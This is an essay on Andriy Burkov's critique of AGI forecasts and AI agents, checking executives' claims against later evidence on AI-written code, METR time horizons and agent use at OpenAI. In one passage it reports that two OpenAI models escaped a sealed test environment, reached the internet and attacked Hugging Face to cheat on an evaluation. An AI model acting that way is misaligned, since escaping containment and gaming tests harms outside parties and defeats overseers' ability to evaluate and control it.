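# Andriy Burkov on AGI timelines and the claims of AI company leaders

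## Burkov's work and the AGI forecasts of early 2025

Andriy Burkov is a machine learning engineer and textbook author in Quebec City, and a widely read critic of forecasts that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is near. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. In early 2025 the heads of three leading AI developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all spoke as if AGI were at most a few years away. Burkov replied that nobody had a clear idea how to build it, and that the executives were promoting their businesses.

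### Career and publications

Burkov started working with the internet in 1998, at 18, in Sevastopol. He wrote small programs that checked a computer games site for new articles and emailed him when one appeared. He later studied at Université Laval in Quebec. His master's thesis, *Adaptive Dynamics Learning and Q-initialization in the Context of Multiagent Learning* (Burkov, 2007), dealt with multi-agent systems, in which several agents act independently and exchange information to produce a joint result. He continued to work on the subject in his doctorate, around 2010.

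The difficulty in that field is that each agent's best plan depends on what the others do. *An Approximate Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Computation Technique for Repeated Games* (Burkov and Chaib-draa, 2010) illustrates this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −1. In a single round, a player always gets more by defecting, whatever the other does.

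Over many rounds, the answer depends on how much the players care about the future. Let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight of each round relative to the one before, and let a player's average payoff be (1 − γ)(v₀ + γv₁ + γ²v₂ + …), where vₜ is the payoff in round t. Suppose the opponent cooperates until the first betrayal and defects forever after. A player who always cooperates averages 2. A player who betrays gets 3 once and 0 from then on, for an average of 3(1 − γ). Cooperation is therefore at least as good as betrayal when γ is at least 1/3.

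Burkov and Chaib-draa's algorithm searches for mutually stable plans of this kind in repeated games generally. It splits a large box of possible payoffs into smaller boxes and discards those that cannot contain an equilibrium. The resulting strategies are finite automata, small tables of states and rules that a machine with limited memory can follow. *Repeated games for multiagent systems* (Burkov and Chaib-draa, 2013) later surveyed the wider literature. An engineer can read off what a finite automaton will do in every situation, but nobody can do that with the "AI agents" of 2025, which are built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Burkov's later objection to teams of LLM agents starts from that difference.

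His working life has been less theoretical. He worked for a time at Fujitsu and also joined WANTED Analytics, a Quebec City firm of about 30 people. The American consultancy CEB bought the firm, Gartner bought CEB, and Gartner later sold the business, which became TalentNeuron. In a March 2025 interview, SuperDataScience's *LLMs and Agents Are Overhyped, with Dr. Andriy Burkov* (2025), Burkov said he had "changed four companies" without changing his chair. TalentNeuron sells data on the labor market. It uses some 35,000 to 40,000 programs to download job postings from the web, and Burkov leads the machine learning team that interprets them, which had four people at the time of the interview. The team has to work out that "JS" and "JavaScript" are the same skill, and that in "you must excel in Word" only Word is a skill.

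Burkov uses the technology he criticizes. His team adopted early language models around 2018 or 2019. By 2025 it was building a system that writes the downloading programs, and that system could fully automate about half of the websites. He said recent models were "really strong" at transferring a task from one language to another. He objected to the gap between what working systems do and what sales presentations claim.

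Burkov is best known for his books. *The Hundred-Page Machine Learning Book* was followed by *Machine Learning Engineering*, a Covid-era project about applying machine learning to business problems, and *The Hundred-Page Language Models Book*, which appeared in early 2025. He calls the set "a duology with a spin-off". He also runs his own publishing company, True Positive. In March 2025 his LinkedIn newsletter had nearly 900,000 subscribers. He sends out a weekly list of AI links on Substack as well, and Reletter's directory entry, *True Positive Weekly*, shows it still appearing in 2026.

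Burkov has a large readership, but the record of what he thinks is surprisingly thin. His weekly list consists of other people's work, and his opinions appear mostly in short posts. He told SuperDataScience that he filters himself on LinkedIn but is "more like myself" on Twitter (now X). While he worked at Gartner, its rules on what employees could say online restricted him further. Interviews with him are rare, though the publishing platform Leanpub lists one on its podcast. He gave his reasons most fully in the March 2025 conversation, so his views are best documented for that month. His posts can show that he kept or changed a view, but they seldom include his reasons.

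### What a language model does

Burkov explains language models through an older kind that relies only on word counts. To predict the word after "she rides a", this kind of model uses every occurrence of that phrase in a large collection of text. If the next word is "horse" 100 times and "car" the other 70 times, the model gives "horse" a probability of 100/170, about 59%, and "car" the remaining 41%. Asked to continue the phrase, it picks the word with the highest count and produces "she rides a horse".

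This works well for short contexts, and Burkov notes that phone keyboards still do it, but it fails for long ones. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10¹² possible three-word sequences, already too many to count properly. A thousand words is an ordinary input today, and there are 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of that length. Practically every passage that long is new, so the model has no counts to divide. *Classical Language Models*, a textbook chapter, describes a second defect, the inability to generalize. For example, a model that has counted every word after "she rides a" has learned nothing about "my aunt rode a".

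Neural networks avoided both problems by dropping the table of counts. A network turns each word into a list of numbers, passes the lists through many layers of arithmetic and outputs a probability for every possible next word. During training, an automatic procedure compares those probabilities with the word that came next and slightly adjusts the network's internal settings, called parameters, to reduce the error. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar numbers, so the network can sensibly guess what follows "my aunt rode a" even if that phrase never occurred in its training text.

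An LLM is a very large network of this sort. Its developers first train it to predict the next word or word fragment across a huge body of text, then train it further to answer questions and do tasks. A *reasoning model* is an LLM that has also learned to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Burkov described to SuperDataScience how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one, called R1. The developers take a mathematics problem whose answer they know, say 42, and have the model write many solutions. Those that end in 42 get a reward of one and the rest get zero, and training makes the rewarded kind more likely. For programming tasks, a computer runs the code and checks the result, so neither kind of task needs a human expert to grade the solutions. DeepSeek published its work as a recipe anyone could follow, and Burkov thought it was probably the most important event in the field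 since ChatGPT.

An *AI agent* is an LLM set up to pursue a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor.

Burkov's doubts about such systems depend heavily on whether a problem is *in distribution*, meaning that it resembles the data the model saw in training. Models do well on such problems but can fail without warning on those that are out of distribution. In *Sam Altman thinks that AGI is basically a solved problem*, published in January 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of LLMs, pointed to a test of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on problems from the Putnam mathematics competition. Its performance fell by 30% when researchers changed details as minor as the names of variables. Burkov is more concerned with companies that build on LLMs, which cannot know beforehand whether their own problems are in distribution because developers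 almost never release their training data.

### The forecasts

On 5 January 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on his blog that the company was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". VentureBeat (2025) noted the next day that the post gave no timeline for this. Altman did give a year for a smaller development, writing that agents might "join the workforce" during 2025 and make a real difference to how much companies produce (quoted by McKay in *OpenAI Says it Knows how to Build AGI*).

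In February, Altman wrote in *Three Observations* that "systems that start to point to AGI are coming into view", a weaker claim than January's. He also used a looser definition. OpenAI's standing definition, which McKay quotes, was "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans in most economically valuable work". Altman now called AGI "a weakly defined term" and described it as a system able to "tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields". A system could meet his description and fall well short of OpenAI's, since matching people in many fields is a lower bar than beating them at most paid work. Goldman (2025) reported in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* that by August Altman was saying the term was not useful.

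Dario Amodei of Anthropic was more willing to name years. In March, Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really coming*, reported that Amodei had said the milestone "could come as early as 2026". In January 2025 Amodei said he was "more confident than I've ever been" that powerful capabilities were close and gave an estimate of two to three years, which points to 2027 or the start of 2028. In the autumn of 2024, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had been saying "as soon as 10 years". By January 2025 his estimate was "probably three to five years away", or 2028 to 2030.

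The forecasts had moved because reasoning models had arrived in the meantime and were improving fast. One benchmark used science questions that people with a doctorate in the field can mostly answer but outsiders cannot, even with half an hour of web searching. OpenAI's GPT-4 did little better than guessing in 2023. In late 2024, o1 scored about 70%, roughly level with the experts, and its successor o3, announced that December, scored higher than they did.

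In his February post, Altman also gave a general argument for expecting further progress. He wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". This means each tenfold increase in resources gives the same improvement, so going from 10 units to 100 gains as much as going from 1 to 10. Although each further improvement is then more expensive, Altman argued that investors have no reason to stop, because the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year and each equal step in intelligence is worth far more than the last.

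Even if all of that is right, it leaves open whether more resources would carry the same methods all the way to general intelligence or produce systems that keep improving on problems resembling their training data but stay unreliable elsewhere. Marcus held that nobody had a principled solution to this unreliability. Altman's post did not address it, beyond allowing that a future software agent would be "surprisingly bad" at some things.

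### The doubters

Many researchers shared the doubt. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a US-based scientific society, surveyed its community for a study published in March 2025. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would yield AGI.

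According to AAAI (2025), 475 people took part in the survey. Of these, 67% were affiliated mainly with academia and 19% with corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. Respondents could choose which topics to answer. For instance, slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI. So the 76% is probably a share of those who chose to answer the AGI questions, who may number far fewer than 475.

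The wording of the question matters more than the sample. It was about whether scaling alone would lead to AGI with any current approach, including LLMs, not about when AGI would come. A respondent could therefore answer "very unlikely" and still expect a new idea to produce AGI by 2030. Many did think current approaches were missing something. In the questions on reasoning, 61.8% said human-level reasoning would need at least half symbolic AI (methods built on explicit rules and logic). The survey is evidence against the claim that existing methods need only more money, but it is much weaker evidence about Hassabis's forecast of three to five years.

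Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the news agency AFP in February 2025 that "just scaling up LLMs" would not lead to human-level AI, but was also speaking of AGI in "several years". Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt was more sceptical, and thought computers would take a long time to match human intelligence, "if ever". Kersting also shared Burkov's suspicion of the companies' motives, saying they had made big investments, "and they have to pay off".

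Academics were not all on one side. Barfield names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most honored researchers, among those warning of the dangers of powerful AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a program on AI's future at Cambridge, offered Barfield an explanation for the split other than salesmanship. He said people who are optimistic about present techniques are more likely to work at the companies betting on them. If he is right, the executives may have believed what they said, and a poll of mostly academics will lean the other way for the same reason.

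Doubts continued after the spring. In October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the trial-and-error learning behind reasoning models, had called LLMs a "dead end". The same month, Andrej Karpathy, who helped lead OpenAI in its early years, said AGI was about a decade away. He described this as five to ten times more pessimistic than many public predictions, but added that ten years should count as "a very bullish timeline".

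## Executives' forecasts as marketing, and how the forecasts turned out

### The argument from incentives

In the March 2025 SuperDataScience interview, the host, Jon Krohn, gave Burkov a list of optimistic predictions. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was calling 2025 the year of AI agents. Marc Benioff, who runs the business-software company Salesforce, expected agents to take over the labor force. Burkov replied that such people represent companies that answer to shareholders, and that they will make any legal statement that raises the share price. A listener therefore learns little from such a statement, because the executive would have made it whether or not it was true.

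Agents run on the chips that Nvidia sells, so investors who believe everyone will run agents conclude that everyone will need to buy those chips. Salesforce started out by declaring traditional software dead, with a logo that crossed out the word "software". Software rented over the web did grow, but traditional software remained in use. Burkov said Salesforce was now declaring rented software dead and agents its successor, and he doubted that too. Salesforce is the better of his two examples because it includes an earlier claim that turned out half right, whereas he offered only a motive against Huang.

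Krohn's list also included Andrej Karpathy, but Burkov made an exception for him. His reason wasn't whether Karpathy had anything to sell, but that Karpathy is careful with words and posts ideas about how things might go without predicting that they will. Karpathy's estimate that October that AGI was ten years away supports Burkov's judgment.

Burkov was harsher in another podcast interview, around mid-2025. According to the host's summary, he complained of unethical people who make unsubstantiated claims, scare the public and push the gullible into terrible decisions. He also called LLMs the most incredible technical advance since the personal computer. His documented criticism is of companies and executives in general. Krohn was the one who named Huang and Benioff, and Burkov did not discuss the AGI dates that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had given.

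The argument also applies to OpenAI and Anthropic, with a small change. As private companies in 2025, they had no public share price to raise, but they needed investors. Fortune (2025) observed that predictions of AGI help justify hundreds of billions of dollars in spending.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI by 2030. An executive would announce it with 95% probability if it were coming and 90% if it were not, because the announcement helps the company either way. After hearing the announcement, the listener should raise the estimate to (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.90), or about 21%, so the announcement is nearly useless as evidence. Whatever motive executives have for talking up AGI, their announcement should lower the estimate only if they are more likely to make it when AGI is not coming than when it is. Burkov's argument is therefore a reason to ignore the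 forecasts, but it does not show that they are false.

### What came of the forecasts

Most of the AGI dates from early 2025 have not yet come due, and Amodei's "as early as 2026" named only a possibility.

Another of Amodei's forecasts had a much shorter deadline. In March 2025 he told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code in "three to six months", which put the deadline at September 2025. He added that it might be writing essentially all code in twelve months. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) reprinted his words a year later to check their accuracy.

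Amodei's forecast did not come true. The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, about the forecast, and Claude graded it "F". Drawing on industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code and only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's reading of surveys is poor evidence for exact figures, but the shortfall is so large that they hardly matter. Rahul Sonwalkar, founder of the startup Julius AI, was less critical, saying he would not have been surprised if AI was writing or first drafting 90% of frontend code, the part of a website or app that users interact with.

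A more charitable reading is that Amodei meant only Anthropic. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, read the forecast this way in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) and still doubted that it had come true. By then Amodei had told Benioff, in effect, that AI was already writing 90% of Anthropic's code, which Redwood understood to be untrue. That is more damaging than the missed date, which may have been an honest mistake, because Amodei could have looked up the share of code at Anthropic.

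The figures for 2026 are much higher but vary. In January Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, wrote on X that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated. Fortune (2026) reported that Cherny had not edited code by hand for more than two months and had submitted 49 code changes in two days. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, put Claude's share at "90%-plus" on a podcast, according to TechSpot. The Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm, gave a lower figure in *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, published on 4 June 2026. It said Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebase in May, according to State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026).

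"More than 80%" and "90%-plus" can both be true, but "pretty much 100%" in January is hard to reconcile with the May figure unless Cherny was counting something else, such as first drafts. The offhand numbers were higher than the one in the written report, as one would expect from Burkov's argument. Other people then exaggerated the report too. State of AI corrected a widely shared post claiming that 80% of Anthropic's engineers had "moved to agents", when the 80% was a share of code.

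Still, Amodei was right about the direction. Claude's share of Anthropic's code rose from the low single digits before Claude Code's first release in February 2025 to more than 80% about fifteen months later. Daring Fireball had saved the forecast expecting it to look laughable later, but concluded that Amodei was wrong only insofar as his remarks were "too facile". For Anthropic's own code, believing the forecast and adding a year would have been more accurate than ignoring it.

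However, the share of code that AI writes does not measure its share of the work, and more code does not necessarily mean a proportional increase in work done. Anthropic's engineers shipped about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but The Decoder (2026) called the real productivity gain unclear.

Some executives' claims are about things that have supposedly already happened, so they can be checked now. In March 2026 a radiologist named White objected to Amodei's account of what AI had done to the specialty. White was used to marketing hype, but not to "straight-faced use of the past tense" for something that had not occurred. Radiology Business' *Radiologists criticize Anthropic CEO’s recent comments about the specialty* reports that White accused Huang of similarly misleading remarks the previous November, and linked such claims to the money at stake.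 Anthropic had raised $30 billion in February. Radiologists also have an interest, since their jobs are in question, but they are well placed to know whether their work has changed.

Altman also made a claim about the present when he said on the Relentless podcast on 25 July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity." The singularity usually means a point at which AI improves itself so fast that people can no longer follow or direct it. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in an attempt to cheat on an internal evaluation. Fortune (2026) reported that some people called the incident a marketing stunt. That suspicion takes Burkov's argument too far, because Hugging Face confirmed what had happened, as Riemer and Peter (2026) point out in *Sam Altman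 says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*.

Altman's remark is much weaker than the incident. Nobody has a test for the singularity, so nothing that happens later can prove him wrong. Seven weeks earlier, Favaro and Clark had written that AI able to design its own successor without human help did not yet exist, though it "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". If "singularity" means such self-improvement, Altman spoke too soon. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and has warned about AI for years, wrote the same thing on X, but his companies also build AI.

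### Warnings, and Burkov's own interests

Lab leaders also say things that look bad for business, which counts against the view that they say only what sells. In May 2025 Amodei told the news site Axios that AI would destroy a great many office jobs. Anthropic accompanied its June 2026 report with a call for a way to pause AI development worldwide and verify that everyone had stopped. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) describes the argument that such a mechanism should exist before AI can build itself.

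Sceptics reply that warnings also work as marketing. CNN (2025) called Amodei's job forecast "calibrated to sound just outrageous enough" to draw attention to Anthropic, which had released a major update to Claude days before. The entrepreneur Mark Cuban disputed the forecast itself, writing that more than two million people once worked as secretaries and that new companies with new jobs would raise total employment this time too.

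CNN's point is fair, but if promises and warnings both count as advertising, no statement an executive could make would count against the theory, and the theory can't help us decide which statements to believe. It is more useful to ask what the speaker stands to lose by making a statement. Anthropic loses little by warning that AI will replace office workers, since the warning also advertises to employers what Claude might do for them. Calling for a pause that would bind only if every rival joined also carries little risk, at least until the rivals agree. Neither statement is much evidence that Amodei is sincere, or any evidence that he isn't. Ó hÉigeartaigh suggests that people who believe in the technology go to work at the companies betting on it, which accounts for both the promises and the warnings without supposing that anyone is lying.

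Burkov has books to sell too. The SuperDataScience interview appeared about a month after *The Hundred-Page Language Models Book*, and Krohn offered five copies to listeners who shared or commented on the post about the episode. A reputation for criticizing hype helps an author who publishes his own books. But the sales copy for that book describes LLMs as reshaping white-collar work at a pace matched only by the personal computer. Burkov profits both from readers who think LLMs matter a great deal and from readers who are tired of hearing so. His financial interests don't clearly favor either view, and his judgments of particular models have to be assessed on the evidence.

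### DeepSeek R1

Burkov wrote to Krohn before the interview that DeepSeek had "crushed" OpenAI and Anthropic. He meant that DeepSeek had removed what protected the leading companies from competition. He did not mean that its reasoning model R1 had the best scores, since new models overtake old ones all the time.

Part of that protection was the cost of training. Burkov thought training a new model had previously cost $20 million to $50 million and now cost perhaps $5 million to $10 million. (He called this a 500% decrease, but it is 75% to 80%.) Independent versions of DeepSeek's published method were already online. DeepSeek's model was also cheaper to use. By Burkov's figures, OpenAI charged about $60 per million output tokens (the word fragments a model produces), while DeepSeek charged $2.

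Burkov put most weight on data. To turn a next-word predictor into something that solves problems, companies had paid experts to write example conversations, which he guessed had cost billions. DeepSeek replaced much of that work with the automatically checked answers described earlier. The method also works outside mathematics. A developer can take a public program, delete a self-contained block of code, have the model rewrite it and see whether the whole program compiles. For a logic puzzle about a murder, the developer only needs to know in advance who the killer is. Burkov said DeepSeek had produced close to a million examples without experts. The checks are crude, since a program can compile and still do the wrong thing, but they cost almost nothing to repeat.

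He concluded from this that the biggest companies had lost "any competitive advantage" after holding it for two years, and that anyone could now build an R1 at home.

Several steps in Burkov's argument are weak. The $60 and $2 figures are prices, which include whatever margin the seller can get, so a 30-fold price difference does not show that R1 was 30 times cheaper to run. Burkov also said that a user could spend the $60 in five minutes of conversation. A million tokens is around 750,000 words, and no chatbot writes that much in five minutes, although long input documents also cost money. His training costs were rough estimates, and the cost of training one model excludes salaries and failed experiments.

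Burkov himself raised the larger problem a few minutes later. Asked whether DeepSeek's models were open source, he said that nobody can reproduce a model without its training data. Developers were using 15 to 20 trillion tokens for the first stage of training, while the public datasets held four or five trillion, and with so much less data "you cannot really hope to reach state-of-the-art". DeepSeek's method teaches reasoning to a model that is already capable, so anyone using it needs such a model first. People could download one that DeepSeek had already trained and build on it, which was a real change, but they still depended on a company with the data and the computers.

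The market has treated the leading AI companies as having an advantage. Willison (2026), a software developer with a widely read AI blog, links to a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic's quarterly revenue had risen nearly 50% to $16.8 billion ahead of its initial public offering. Customers would not have spent that much if they had an equally good substitute at a thirtieth of the price, though revenue is not profit and fast growth does not show that a lead will last. Burkov correctly predicted that the method would be hard to keep secret, but he overestimated how much the companies' position depended on it.

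### Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of open-weight models. Each model has many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each word. The mid-sized model, Maverick, has 400 billion parameters but uses 17 billion at a time. Meta claimed in its announcement, which Willison quotes, that Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash "across a broad range of widely reported benchmarks".

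Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had come second on LM Arena, a site where people compare answers from anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. On 8 April the site's operators revealed that Meta had entered a version tuned to please voters. The version that the public could download ranked far lower, just ahead of the small GPT-4o-mini. On a coding test called Aider, it did about as well as Qwen 2.5 Coder, an older model less than a tenth of its size. FastML's *Llama 4 smells bad* collects these results. There were also rumors that Meta had trained the models on the test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, called this "simply not true", according to ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores*. Even if the rumors are false, the LM Arena episode is a better example of Burkov's complaint than Huang or Benioff, because outsiders could compare what the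 company advertised with what it shipped.

Burkov drew a different lesson from the release, writing on X that 30 trillion training tokens and 2 trillion parameters had not made a model without reasoning training better than smaller models that had it. He concluded, "Model and data size scaling are over." Marcus (2025) quotes the post in *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can’t reason*.

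That goes further than the evidence from Llama 4 supports. The model with 2 trillion parameters was Behemoth, which Meta had announced but not released, so nobody outside the company could test it. If Maverick could only match a much smaller model, also non-reasoning but specialized in code, the likelier explanation is that Meta had built a poor model for its size. That would be little evidence of how a well-built large model would perform.

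Burkov was more careful in a longer passage, which Willison (2025) posted on 6 April. He cited OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as a second disappointment and limited his conclusion to models without reasoning training, for which greater size "no longer provides benefits". He added that reasoning training works only where a computer can score the result. Until recently, he said, that had meant mathematics, logic and code, but it had just begun to include factual questions that a model answers by running several searches.

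Burkov's longer passage has held up much better than the slogan. Marcus used the slogan to support his view that LLMs are the wrong approach altogether, and in the same article cited a study by Mahdavi and colleagues in which LLMs fell well short on Olympiad-level mathematics problems. That summer an OpenAI reasoning model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This result was less surprising given Burkov's passage than given Marcus's view, because Burkov had listed mathematics among the subjects where training still worked. He had also listed code, which helps explain why Amodei's forecast about code came as close as it did.

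Burkov ended the passage by advising businesses outside those fields to start building their own datasets, because improvements in general-purpose models would "no longer be a threat" to them. This advice looks doubtful. In the podcast where he gave the 90% figure, Rao also said that Claude produces financial statements for Anthropic's finance department and can generate its monthly financial review. Anthropic sells Claude, so his claims call for some caution. Accounts are also partly checkable, since a computer can tell whether the totals agree, so they test Burkov's advice less severely than work where nobody can score the answer.

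## The prediction that AI agents would fail, and what agents have done since

The executives promoting agents had something to sell, but Burkov also had technical reasons for expecting agents to fail. Before the March 2025 interview, he told Krohn by email that AI agents "won't fly". As Krohn relayed it on SuperDataScience, Burkov said agents would "never work in real life" because one agent is just an LLM under a new name and nobody can debug several agents working together.

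In the interview itself, he made a weaker prediction than "never", and it has held up better. He said some uses would probably be good, and the best he could imagine was an agent that searches the web, extracts what bears on a business decision and puts it in a report. LLMs learn from web text, so this task is about as close to their training data as a task can be. He doubted that many people needed it. He gets an email whenever someone mentions one of his books online, and a scheduled Google search is enough for that. He was "very much skeptical" about everything else.

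### Hidden training data

A company usually tries an agent on some test cases before using it. Burkov objects that the staff who write the tests can only include cases they think of, and customers send others. When the agent fails, the company does not know how to fix it. The failing cases may be just outside the training data, where a few added examples would fix them, or so far outside that no number of examples would. The company can't tell which without the training data, which is hidden.

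Burkov gave the example of an agent working on its own in a company's internal network. It finds old software holding salaries and performance reviews, a SharePoint site full of outdated documents, a code repository and some documentation, none of which it has ever seen. It has been told that it is a helpful, intelligent agent that should find problems and fix them. He said such agents "will break their teeth quite fast".

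This is a good argument against trusting an agent just because it passed a demonstration, but a weaker argument that the agent will fail, since a company that doesn't know whether its task is in distribution can't conclude that it is outside it. The company can estimate the failure rate without access to the training data by running the agent on a sample of real cases, alongside its staff, and counting the failures. This doesn't show why the agent fails, and the rate may change when the work does. Burkov's own list also includes the documentation, which an agent can read on the job as a new employee would.

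### Debugging a team of agents

To find a fault in an ordinary program, a programmer sets a breakpoint, where the program stops, and then runs one command at a time and watches the values change. If the program is one of 26 agents, stopping it leaves the other 25 running, so the situation the programmer wants to examine keeps changing. Any system of independent programs has this problem. Burkov's remedy is complete control over every participant, with a fixed schedule and a fixed format for messages, so that an abnormal message stands out.

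Burkov thought LLM agents could not be debugged, because a programmer who stops one and looks inside finds a neural network, with no faulty line to correct. He said an agent "either works or it doesn't."

Burkov overstated the first half of the problem. The software around an LLM agent can record every message and make the agent wait between steps, which gives programmers a good deal of control over the schedule. But a record of what an agent did doesn't explain why it did it, and without that explanation a programmer cannot be sure that a fix for one failure will prevent the next.

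### Accumulating errors

Burkov's remaining argument came from his own engineering work. His team was building a system that writes programs to download job postings. On each website, the system has to make perhaps 15 decisions, such as which link leads to the careers section, whether it has arrived there, and which piece of text is the job title. He said that with a 15% chance of error at each decision, the chance of reaching the destination tends to zero "very fast".

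If each step goes wrong with probability *e*, the chance that *n* steps all go right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

| Error at each step | 3 steps all succeed | 15 steps all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 61% | 9% |
| 5% | 86% | 46% |
| 3% | 91% | 63% |
| 1% | 97% | 86% |

The formula assumes that any error ruins the job and that nobody corrects errors along the way. If a check after each step fixes 80% of the errors, an error rate of 15% falls to 3%, and the chance of getting through 15 steps rises from 9% to 63%.

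The formula also assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at the next. Suppose the system fails at every step on 15% of websites and never fails on the rest. The average error per step is still 15%, but the system completes its task on 85% of websites. A per-step error rate is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent will finish a job, unless one also knows whether the errors are spread across all cases or concentrated in the hard ones.

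### What Burkov built instead

Burkov's team used LLMs at all of those decision points, but as placeholders to get a working prototype. Four people would have needed years to train 15 separate models, whereas telling an LLM to decide whether a piece of text is a job title takes almost no time. The team would then find the weakest step and replace the LLM there with a classifier, a model trained to sort inputs into fixed categories. They would test the classifier on examples held back from training. Burkov spoke of reaching 95% accuracy, or 99% if needed. According to the table, 15 steps at 95% each would still fail more than half the time, so a long chain needs the higher figure.

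He expected other companies to accept this eventually, but he said people would "still pretend" for the rest of 2025, and maybe part of 2026, that LLMs work well enough without further training.

Burkov's team built a customer chatbot that cannot hallucinate, or present an invented statement as fact. The usual remedy is to fetch a relevant document and have the LLM answer from it. Burkov guessed that this cuts hallucinations from 20% or 30% of answers to 1% or 2%. He wanted none, and said the only way to achieve that was not to let an LLM write the answer.

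If a user asks what nurses earn in San Francisco, an LLM extracts the occupation and place, and other software matches them to entries in TalentNeuron's lists. The chatbot displays the matched entries so the user can see how it interpreted the question. It then inserts the salary from the database into a prewritten sentence. The chatbot can still misread a question. The database can also be wrong, but a user who searched it directly would get the same wrong number.

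A chatbot that relies on templates answers only the kinds of question its builders foresaw. Burkov acknowledged that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could not write templates for everything people ask. An agent that has to deal with unforeseen situations cannot rely on them either.

### Longer tasks

Burkov's prediction looked reasonable for the rest of 2025. In October, Karpathy complained that the industry was pretending agents were amazing when "it's slop". Roytburg (2025) reports in *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?* that Karpathy thought agents reasoned too poorly, perceived too little of the software around them and struggled with their tools. Unlike Burkov, he expected engineers to overcome these problems with time.

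METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has the best-known measure of their progress. It gives a model many tasks, mostly in software, and rates each by how long a skilled person takes to do it. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), published in the same month as Burkov's interview, found that this time horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years.

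GPT-5, released that summer, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, according to figures copied from METR's report in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). By early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, though the true value could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks that long. In January, Cotra had guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with about a 20% chance of passing 40 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

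In November METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they could finish was doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the older pace. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, so "a week" is approximate, but even with a large error, agents would be able to finish far longer tasks than they could when Burkov dismissed them.

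METR also added tasks that a computer cannot grade. It asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving on these kinds of tasks too. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier were "clearly below" it.

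### Agents at work

Burkov's prediction was about real life, so results from actual work matter more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents complete tasks for the company's own researchers without the researchers stepping in. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so some of the increase may reflect a better choice of tasks.

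The prediction that agents would "never work in real life" is false on this evidence. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices, and said in a survey that they would rather lose 40% of their team's staff than the agents. The question was hypothetical and OpenAI sells agents, but a company would not use agents on that scale if they didn't work. OpenAI also shows no sign of the return to hand-trained models that Burkov expected by now, although a developer of LLMs would be among the least likely companies to make that change.

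Still, agents finished fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

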